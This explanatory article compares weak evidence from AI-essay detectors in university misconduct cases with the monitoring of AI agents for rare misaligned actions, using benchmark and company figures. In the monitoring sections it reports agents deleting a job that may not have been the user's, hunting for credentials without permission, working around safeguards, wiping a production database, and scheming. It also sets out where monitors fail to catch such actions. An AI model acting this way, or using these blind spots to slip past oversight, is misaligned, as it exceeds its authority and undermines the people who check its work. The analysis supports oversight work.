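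In her ruling, Marber did not find that Turnitin was unreliable, or that the two other detectors were right. Adelphi had defended Turnitin in its court papers as "reliable, accurate and an important tool", but the judge did not need to decide whether it was. She also did not rule on who wrote the essay. CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins* reports that the court found Newby had not used AI to cheat, but the opinion contains no such finding.

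Considering the two contrary results could have changed the outcome, but Adelphi would have needed to find out how often those detectors miss AI text. Suppose that 10% of essays in the course were AI-generated and that Turnitin's flag raised the probability that Newby's was one of them to 91%. If each of the other detectors misses half of all AI text, rarely flags human writing and errs independently, two clean results lower that probability to about 72%. If each misses only 10%, they lower it to about 9%.

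Steptoe, a law firm, compares Newby's case with *Yang v. Neprash*, in which a doctoral student sued University of Minnesota officials after the university expelled him for allegedly using AI in an exam. The professor had relied on differences between the exam answers and the student's earlier writing, and on ideas that the class hadn't covered, rather than on a detector. In October 2025, a federal court dismissed the suit because the student had received detailed notice, an advocate, a full chance to present evidence and an appeal.

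The two rulings rested mainly on procedure, although Steptoe treats Newby's case as a warning against relying too much on detectors. A university can therefore win in court with weak evidence, such as a professor's sense of a student's style, and lose with stronger evidence if it handles the case badly.

### References that don't exist

Doubts about detectors matter less when a panel has evidence that anyone can check. Ali reports in *Dubai court upholds student's dismissal over AI-generated thesis misconduct* that on 29 October 2026, Dubai's Court of Cassation upheld a university's dismissal of a master's student in law. An investigator had concluded that the student used AI to generate parts of a thesis and copied other material without acknowledgement. The student argued that AI detectors were too unreliable to prove misconduct.

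The court replied that doubts about detectors did not invalidate the other evidence. An expert appointed by the appeal court had found inaccurate or fabricated references, including judicial rulings that didn't exist or that the thesis misrepresented. The student objected that the expert should not have examined the references, but the court considered them relevant to the integrity of the work. It also rejected the student's claim for 100,000 dirhams in compensation, for which the student had to prove wrongdoing by the university, actual damage and a causal link between them.

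An invented court ruling in a law thesis is strong evidence of misconduct, whether a person or an AI invented it, but weaker evidence that AI wrote the surrounding text. One of three cases the Dutch Council of State decided in the summer of 2026 involved a University of Groningen marketing student whose thesis had AI-generated errors in its reference list. Cursor's *AI use in a thesis is not always fraud, highest court rules* (2026) reports that the student immediately admitted asking ChatGPT to reorganise the list and showed an earlier version without the errors.

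The examination board still found fraud. It concluded that AI had also invented three sources that the main text cited but the reference list omitted. For each of the three, the judge found a relevant academic source online by the named author and from the right year "after a simple search". The student was cleared. Two other students lost their cases before the same court, which requires solid evidence for a finding of AI fraud. Cursor notes that judges in such disputes rarely check the thesis themselves and mainly consider whether the university followed its rules.

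The sixth of the English and Welsh complaints raised a similar question. Turnitin had flagged a postgraduate's essay, which also contained references that the university believed AI had invented. The student blamed poor record-keeping and provided the correct sources and earlier drafts. The university treated the fake references as a strong sign of AI use but did not explain why it rejected the student's account. After the OIA raised concerns, the university offered to reconsider the case.

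The three cases differ in what the false references could prove. The Dubai student's thesis misrepresented the law, which was a serious fault even if AI had played no part. The Groningen student had an earlier reference list without the errors, so the errors proved only that AI had reformatted it. The postgraduate's drafts might have supported an equally innocent explanation, but the university hadn't shown that it had considered them.

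### Keeping the detector or switching it off

Turnitin warns on its website, as quoted by Bergin, that its reports "may not always be accurate" and that the score should not be the "sole basis for adverse actions against a student". It recommends further scrutiny and human judgement. After the Adelphi ruling, a Turnitin spokeswoman told Newsday that the product is "one, but not the only, tool" for educators.

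A university can easily stop relying on a detector's flag alone without making its decisions much more reliable. ACU's guidance listed several other signs of AI use that lecturers could report. Some, such as fabricated quotations, are strong evidence that something is wrong. Others, such as repetitive material and a lack of typing errors, are weak evidence. A spellchecker could also explain the lack of errors, so adding it to a flag hardly strengthens the case against the student.

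The best argument for keeping detectors is that they can help staff decide which students to talk to. Steptoe recommends treating a flag as a lead to follow up with the student, and letting the student challenge the detector's reliability. Without a detector, lecturers rely more on their own suspicions, which may be worse, as the test of admissions officers suggests. Jim Samuel, an AI researcher at Rutgers University, told Newsday that it is usually hard to be certain enough that a person used AI, but that letting students get top grades with it unchallenged would be "very counterproductive".

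The University of Melbourne has kept Turnitin's detector for use in misconduct cases. Farrago quotes a deputy vice-chancellor, Gregor Kennedy, as saying that the AI report alone "is not a sufficient basis for an allegation of misconduct". The student union's advocacy service says that in 2023 staff made many allegations based solely on the detector's score, but that training and policy changes in 2025 improved matters.

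Following up every flag takes time that universities may not pay for. A Melbourne tutor told the magazine that markers are paid for 30 minutes per essay, but properly investigating whether AI wrote one takes about two hours. At that rate, the 5,400 AI-related referrals reported at ACU would take 10,800 hours, or about six people working full time for a year. If a university can't spare that time, its staff may rely on the detector's score instead, or students may wait months for a decision.

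Several universities have switched off Turnitin's detector because they doubted its accuracy. Vanderbilt did so in 2023, partly because it had estimated 750 wrongly flagged papers, and ACU followed in March 2025. Aformeziem reports that the University of Waterloo in Canada discontinued the tool that September, citing unreliability and the risk of wrongful accusations. Washington State University cancelled it in February 2026 after making its own estimate of wrong flags. Aformeziem also lists Curtin University in Australia, which stopped in January 2026, and the University of California's Los Angeles and San Diego campuses, which decided against detection in 2024, without giving their individual reasons.

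Aformeziem wants British universities to stop using detectors as primary evidence until they have been independently validated. Aformeziem's evidence includes the 2023 test of essays by non-native writers. Newer detectors have done far better since, but researchers have mainly tested Pangram and GPTZero, and most of the flags in these disputes came from Turnitin. A university that relies on the error rate Turnitin reports can't show a panel independent evidence that the rate holds for its students.

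A university that switches off its detector still doesn't know who wrote an essay. Melbourne is moving towards "secure" assessments, such as oral exams and supervised tasks, in which students have little chance to use AI. The tutor who spoke to Farrago worries about what students would lose, because writing an essay teaches them to think and to structure an argument.

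## Monitoring AI agents for rare misaligned actions

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by taking actions, such as running commands or editing files. A university that distrusts its detector can ask students to write in a supervised room, but a company whose agents carry out millions of tasks can't have a person watch each one. Companies instead use monitors, which are classifiers or language models that read what an agent does and flag suspected misbehaviour. Serious misbehaviour appears to be far rarer than AI-written essays, so a monitor needs a much lower false positive rate than an essay detector for the same share of its flags to be right. But a wrong flag on an agent usually does less harm than a wrong flag on a student.

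### What a monitor looks for

In *StepShield*, Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026) call an agent rogue when its actions deviate from its authorised task in ways that cause or risk harm. A misaligned action is one that deviates in this way. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples from the company's records of its programming agent, Claude Code. When a user asked the agent to cancel "my job", it searched a computing cluster and tried to delete the job with the most similar name, though that job could have been someone else's. In another case, the agent hit a login error and began searching for other credentials without asking permission.

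Anthropic lists four possible causes of misaligned actions: overeager attempts to help, honest mistakes, instructions that an attacker has planted in a file or web page, and a model pursuing a goal of its own. The company says it doesn't currently see the last of these in practice. Someone who sees only an attempted deletion often can't tell what caused it, but the right response in all four cases is to block it.

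Monitors differ in what they read. The one in Claude Code reads the user's messages and the agent's actions, and checks each risky action before it takes effect. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so they can't influence the monitor's decision. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it monitors the full trajectories of its GPT-6 Astra model during internal use. A trajectory is the complete record of an agent's work on one task, and OpenAI's monitoring includes the model's reasoning.

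### Two intrusions a day

Computer security researchers faced this problem long before AI agents existed. Intrusion detection systems search a computer network's logs for signs of a break-in. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) used an imaginary office with a few dozen computers to calculate how few false alarms such a system could raise and still be useful.

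1. The office's computers write 1,000,000 log records a day.
2. Two intrusions occur each day, and each leaves traces in about 10 records.
3. Grouping the records in tens gives 100,000 events a day, of which 2 are intrusions.
4. If the system wrongly flags 1 in 100,000 harmless events, it raises about one false alarm a day.
5. A system that catches every intrusion also raises two true alarms, so about two-thirds of its alarms are right. If it catches 70% of intrusions, 58% are right.

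A monitor with a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, which would be excellent for an essay detector, would raise 100 false alarms a day and at most two true ones.

One false alarm a day takes little time to check, but Axelsson worried that staff would stop taking alarms seriously. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, the longer version from 2000, cites studies of people who supervise power stations, paper mills and ships. These suggest that most operators stop trusting an alarm by the time half of its warnings are false. No one had yet run such experiments in computer security. Axelsson also compared the required false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 with published tests of intrusion detectors. A few came close, but several had rates between ten and a thousand times too high.

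The base rate in this example depends on the unit of counting. One event in 50,000 is an intrusion, but every day contains two intrusions. The unit also matters for agents, because one session can include hundreds of actions. Anthropic's monitor wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions. If it checks 100 actions in a harmless session and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one block is 33%. An honest student faces the same risk of a false accusation over 40 essays if the detector has a 1% false positive rate.

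False positives make counts of flagged sessions hard to interpret. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that about 10% of sessions at the company Gusto include a block, and presents this as evidence that the monitor is useful. But at a false positive rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 checked actions would have about a 10% chance of at least one false block, so the figure alone can't show that any of the blocks were right.

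### How well monitors do on benchmarks

Felicia and colleagues tested four monitors on records of programming agents, called trajectories. They started from 127 patterns of real incidents, such as stealing data or installing a hidden way back into a system, and had language models write a rogue and a clean trajectory for each task. The final test used 108 rogue and 108 clean trajectories based on incidents that the monitors' developers had not worked with. The table adds each monitor's likelihood ratio and the share of its flags that would be right if 8.1% of trajectories were rogue.

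| Monitor | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Likelihood ratio | Right flags at 8.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model (GPT-4.1-mini) | 95.4% | 5.6% | 17 | 60% |
| 847 text-matching rules | 86.1% | 77.8% | 1.1 | 9% |
| Rules first, language model for unclear cases | 75.9% | 44.4% | 1.7 | 13% |
| 23 categories of forbidden behaviour | 24.1% | 25.0% | 0.96 | 8% |

A flag from the 847 rules is almost no evidence that a trajectory is rogue. The rules catch 86% of rogue trajectories, but they flag nearly as many clean ones. On rogue trajectories, they fire an average of five steps before anything has gone wrong, so those early flags count as successes only because the agent misbehaved later. Of the rogue trajectories the language model caught, it flagged 89% within three steps of the first rogue action, when someone could still have intervened.

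The estimate that 60% of the language model's flags would be right depends on a small sample. The model wrongly flagged six of 108 clean trajectories, so its true false positive rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 12%. At a base rate of 8.1%, that range means between about 40% and 75% of its flags would be right. The clean trajectories also came from the same tasks as the rogue ones, so ordinary work might look less suspicious and cause fewer false alarms.

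*PreAct-Bench* (2026) sets a harder task, in which a monitor sees only the steps before any openly unethical act and must predict whether the trajectory will lead to one. Its 1,000 trajectories cover areas such as politics, cybersecurity and academic life. In one example, an agent revises the scoring of university applications through changes that seem reasonable individually but together make it easier to favour certain candidates later.

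The researchers call a monitor informative if it misses at most 25% of unethical trajectories and at least 70% of its flags would be right at a base rate of 8%. None of the seven models in their main comparison met both conditions. Gemma3-27B missed only 14%, but just 35% of its flags would be right. GPT-5.4 missed 31%, and all of its flags were right.

Even that perfect score doesn't show that GPT-5.4's flags would be reliable if misbehaviour were rarer. GPT-5.4 apparently flagged none of the ethical trajectories, but there were at most 1,000, so its true false positive rate could still be as high as 0.3%. At that rate, if only 1 trajectory in 100,000 were unethical, about 1 flag in 430 would be correct.

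*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 22 language models as monitors on 3,010 answers, programs and pieces of reasoning, half of them harmless. Models that missed less misbehaviour tended to raise more false alarms (correlation −0.54). When the researchers asked monitors to quote evidence for their flags, the monitors missed fewer open violations of safety rules but wrongly flagged more harmless material. None of these comparisons specifies a base rate of misbehaviour, so they can't show which monitor would be best in use.

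### Unfamiliar failures

A monitor's sensitivity on a benchmark may not hold for misbehaviour that its developers didn't anticipate. Outsiders can't easily test this with commercial products because they don't know what was in the training data. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* by training their own monitors on data that left out seven kinds of failure, including extreme flattery, scheming and lying about failed software calls. They set each threshold so that the monitor flagged 1% of harmless conversations like those in its training data.

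At that threshold, their standard monitor caught 90.8% of familiar failures but an average of only 31.3% across the seven unfamiliar kinds. Among the unfamiliar kinds, the monitor caught 82.7% of conversations in which the model tried to control the user, 0.6% of those in which the model lied about failed or missing software functions, and none of the insecure code.

Feng and colleagues then added a second detector that measures how unusual a conversation is compared with the training data. This raised the average for unfamiliar failures to 38.1%, but the combined monitor also flagged 98.4% of harmless conversations translated into Swahili. Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the second detector's training data reduced that figure to 7.6%. A monitor with a 1% false positive rate on familiar material can therefore flag nearly all harmless material of a new kind, much as free detectors trained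 on English failed on Kazakh.

More training data doesn't reliably solve the problem. Yang and colleagues trained a small model to recognise insecure code, which cut its miss rate there from 59% to zero, but it then missed 86% of cases in which a program cheated on its task by exploiting a loophole in how it would be judged.

The measured performance of Anthropic's monitor for Claude Code depends heavily on the test. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an outside test that placed permitted and forbidden targets next to each other. The table compares that test's result with Anthropic's own. Anthropic changed the monitor between some of these tests, so the rows don't all describe the same version.

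| Test | Share of dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside | 5.7% |
| Synthetic attacks from Apollo Research, after improvements | 7% |
| 1,053 clearly dangerous commands | 11% |
| 52 real overeager actions | 17% |
| Borderline actions in the outside test | 81% |

In the outside test, the monitor blocked 27 of 142 forbidden actions (19%) and 22 of 111 permitted ones (20%), so a block was no evidence that an action was forbidden. The summary of the test is secondhand and the cases were deliberately difficult, but the errors resemble those Anthropic found. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the monitor detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to.

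### Is 8% realistic?

The 8.1% in StepShield reflects the design of a larger test set, in which 639 of 7,935 trajectories are rogue. Felicia and colleagues describe this rate as conservative because other benchmarks report failure rates between 24% and 82%. But those benchmarks put models in situations chosen to provoke failures, so they don't show how often agents fail in ordinary work. The 8% in PreAct-Bench is an estimate of the share of user queries that are malicious. PreAct-Bench acknowledges in a footnote that this differs from how often models misbehave, and calls it the closest available substitute.

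Figures from real use are much lower. Anthropic reports that internal monitoring of its Mythos 5.1 model found the model working around safeguards, or starting other agents with permission checks switched off, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. All were attempts to finish the user's task, and the company found no overtly malicious actions. The true rate could be higher, since the monitoring may have missed cases and a trajectory can contain many completions. Even so, 8% is at least 800 times the reported figure.

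A rate of 8% might be realistic for minor overreach, such as editing a file that the user didn't mention. That rate is hard to believe for the behaviour in StepShield, such as stealing data and secretly mining cryptocurrency, because a company would be unlikely to keep using agents that did this in one task out of twelve.

The next table applies the StepShield language model's error rates to 10 million trajectories at lower base rates.

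| Base rate | Right flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.1% | 772,740 | 514,640 | 60% |
| 1% | 95,400 | 554,400 | 15% |
| 0.01% | 954 | 559,944 | 0.17% |
| 0.001% (1 in 100,000) | 95 | 559,994 | 0.017% |

At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, only 1 flag in about 5,900 is right. If each flag took ten minutes to check, the 560,000 wrong ones would occupy about 50 people for a year. For half of the flags to be right, the false positive rate would have to fall from 5.6% to about 1 in 105,000, close to the requirement Axelsson calculated in 1999.

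### A thousand alerts in five months

OpenAI's monitor for its own coding agents seems to produce far fewer false alarms than this. By March 2026 it had run for five months and covered tens of millions of trajectories, according to a company account reported by SecurityBrief New Zealand. About 1,000 conversations triggered a moderate-severity alert, and many of those came from OpenAI staff deliberately testing the system. None reached the highest level, which is reserved for rare and serious cases such as coherent scheming.

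If "tens of millions" means at least 20 million, the monitor raised a moderate alert on at most 1 conversation in 20,000, so its false positive rate at that level was at most about 0.005%, even if every alert was wrong. At its false positive rate of 5.6%, the StepShield monitor would have flagged about 1.1 million of 20 million harmless trajectories.

Suppose 1 in 100,000 of the 20 million trajectories, or 200, were seriously misaligned, and the monitor caught 190 of them. About one alert in five would then be correct, and the share would be higher if the deliberate tests were excluded. Monitoring can therefore be useful even when the base rate is low, because a language model with a strict threshold can produce a list of alerts short enough for people to read.

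The comparison with StepShield isn't quite fair, however. The 1,000 alerts exclude anything OpenAI's monitor rated below moderate, and ordinary programming probably looks less suspicious than clean trajectories written to match rogue ones. A strict threshold also misses more misbehaviour, and the number of alerts doesn't measure how much.

OpenAI's one piece of evidence about misses is that the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, as well as others they hadn't. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of reports. With 10 reports, the monitor's sensitivity to such cases could be as low as 74%, and with 60, as low as 95%. Employees also report only what they notice, and the monitor may be worse at catching misbehaviour that people overlook.

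### What silence can show

The lack of any alert at the highest level is encouraging, but the limit it places on serious misbehaviour depends on the monitor's sensitivity. Let r be the share of trajectories that are seriously misaligned and s the monitor's sensitivity to them. The monitor then rightly flags a share rs of all trajectories. After N trajectories without a flag, the 95% upper bound on that share is about 3/N, by the same rule that applies to a detector with no errors on N human texts. Dividing by s gives the bound on misbehaviour itself:

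r ≤ 3/(sN).

For 20 million trajectories without an alert, the bound varies enormously with s.

| Sensitivity to serious misalignment | Highest plausible rate |
|---|---|
| 95% | 1 in 6.3 million |
| 31% | 1 in 2.1 million |
| 1% | 1 in 67,000 |
| 0% | No limit |

In the tests by Feng and colleagues, the 31% is the average for unfamiliar failures and the 0% is the result for insecure code. If a monitor can't recognise a kind of scheming, watching more trajectories won't help.

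A company can estimate a monitor's sensitivity, s, by planting examples of misbehaviour and counting how many it flags. If the monitor catches all of 60 planted cases, its sensitivity to cases like those is probably at least 95%. But coherent scheming may never have occurred in the company's real work, so testers have to guess what it would look like. The gap between 90.8% and 31.3% in the experiment by Feng and colleagues shows how far a wrong guess can mislead them.

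The bound also assumes that future trajectories resemble past ones, but a new model may behave differently from the one used during the five quiet months. OpenAI later paused internal use of a new model after several incidents and rebuilt its safeguards around monitoring whole trajectories. A monitor's sensitivity may also fall if a model adapts to being watched.

### The cost of a false alarm

When Anthropic's monitor wrongly blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually finds another way to do its task. The system stops and asks a person only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. A false alarm therefore leads to a retry or, at worst, an interruption. Other monitors send flags to human reviewers, whose time and attention are limited. Missing a harmful action can do far more harm than a false alarm. Felicia and colleagues cite a case from July 2025 in which an AI programming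 assistant wiped a startup's production database.

The cost rule for a university's hearing board also works here. Suppose reviewing a flag costs $20 and catching a misaligned action in time saves $100,000. A review is then worthwhile if the flag has at least a 1-in-5,000 chance of being right, though a university could never punish students on such weak evidence. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, only 1 in 5,900 of the StepShield monitor's flags is right, which is slightly below that threshold.

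A reviewer can also investigate an agent far more thoroughly than a hearing board can investigate a student. The trajectory records every action, so the reviewer doesn't have to reconstruct what happened from drafts. The reviewer can check whether a file is really gone, rerun the agent on the same task in an isolated environment, or suspend every copy of the model during the investigation. One confirmed case is also much stronger evidence about the other copies than one student's cheating is about a classmate.

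Using group statistics also raises fewer objections with AI agents than with people. If one version of a model misbehaves more often than another, a company can review that version's flags first without being unfair to an honest applicant. False alarms can still harm people, though. A developer may lose a day's work or be suspected of telling the agent to do something forbidden.

### Severity tiers and staged review

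*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the dilemma that rare intrusions create for security staff. Acting on every alarm is expensive because most are false, but ignoring them makes the system useless. The paper proposes "waiting-time policies" to avoid both extremes. Companies that monitor agents use severity tiers and staged review for much the same purpose.

Severity tiers let a company match its response to the possible harm. OpenAI's moderate alerts go to its safety oversight and security teams. A company might record minor alerts, have someone read moderate ones within a day, and stop the agent immediately for the most serious. If its monitor rated 1% of 10 million trajectories as minor and 0.01% as moderate, the company would record 100,000 minor alerts, and staff would have to read only the 1,000 moderate ones.

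The base-rate problem is hardest in the highest tier, because the worst behaviour is presumably the rarest. If 1 trajectory in 10 million involves serious scheming and the monitor wrongly puts 1 in a million in the top tier, about ten of every eleven top-tier alerts will be false. That may be acceptable when there are only about eleven alerts to investigate per 10 million trajectories and a miss could be disastrous.

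Staged review uses a quick check to decide which cases get a more careful one. In Claude Code, a fast filter gives a yes-or-no answer and is instructed to block uncertain cases. It wrongly flags 8.5% of harmless actions and misses 6.6% of dangerous ones. The same language model then reasons step by step about only the flagged actions, which lowers the false positive rate to 0.4% but raises the miss rate to 17%.

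The table starts with 10 million actions, 1,000 of them dangerous, and shows how many remain after each of the two stages and a hypothetical third check. The third check keeps 90% of the dangerous actions that reach it and 1% of the harmless ones.

| Stage | Dangerous actions left | Harmless actions left | Share that is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| All actions | 1,000 | 9,999,000 | 0.01% |
| After the fast filter | 934 | 849,915 | 0.1% |
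| After careful reasoning | 830 | 39,996 | 2% |
| After the imaginary third check | 747 | 400 | 65% |

Each stage makes the remaining flags more reliable but misses some dangerous actions, 253 of the 1,000 by the end. Anthropic measured the false positive rate on 10,000 actions by its own employees' agents, but the 17% miss rate is less certain, because it comes from only 52 real cases and could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

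A later stage helps only if it can overturn an earlier stage's mistakes. The StepShield monitor that combined rules with a language model relied on the rules alone whenever their confidence seemed high. Its false positive rate was 44.4%, compared with 5.6% for the language model alone. In Claude Code, the fast filter can clear an action on its own but can't block one, so its many false alarms only require some extra computing.

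### Reviewers who miss rare targets

A person often makes the final check, and people miss a target more often when targets are rare. Psychologists who study visual search call this the prevalence effect. Someone who has approved hundreds of harmless commands may approve a dangerous one out of habit.

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them that it measured how well people catch dangerous commands. In each session, an AI agent asked for permission before running commands, and the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Testers rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's monitor blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

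The testers worked in an artificial environment and may have been less careful than with their own files. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, since it used the study to justify making the monitor the default. Because every session contained exactly one dangerous command, the study can't distinguish the effect of rarity from that of fatigue. But the result is consistent with ordinary use, where people approve 97% of such requests.

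When a reviewer has to confirm each flag, the reviewer's misses reduce the sensitivity of the whole system. If a monitor catches 95% of misaligned trajectories and reviewers recognise half of those, the combined sensitivity is about 48%. A company that reports no confirmed cases should use 48%, not 95%, when it calculates how common misbehaviour could be.

Staged review can help with this problem as well as with the workload. In the example of 10 million actions, one in 10,000 is dangerous, compared with about one in 49 of those left after the second stage. A company can raise that share further by planting known examples of dangerous actions in the queue, which also lets it measure how many its reviewers miss.
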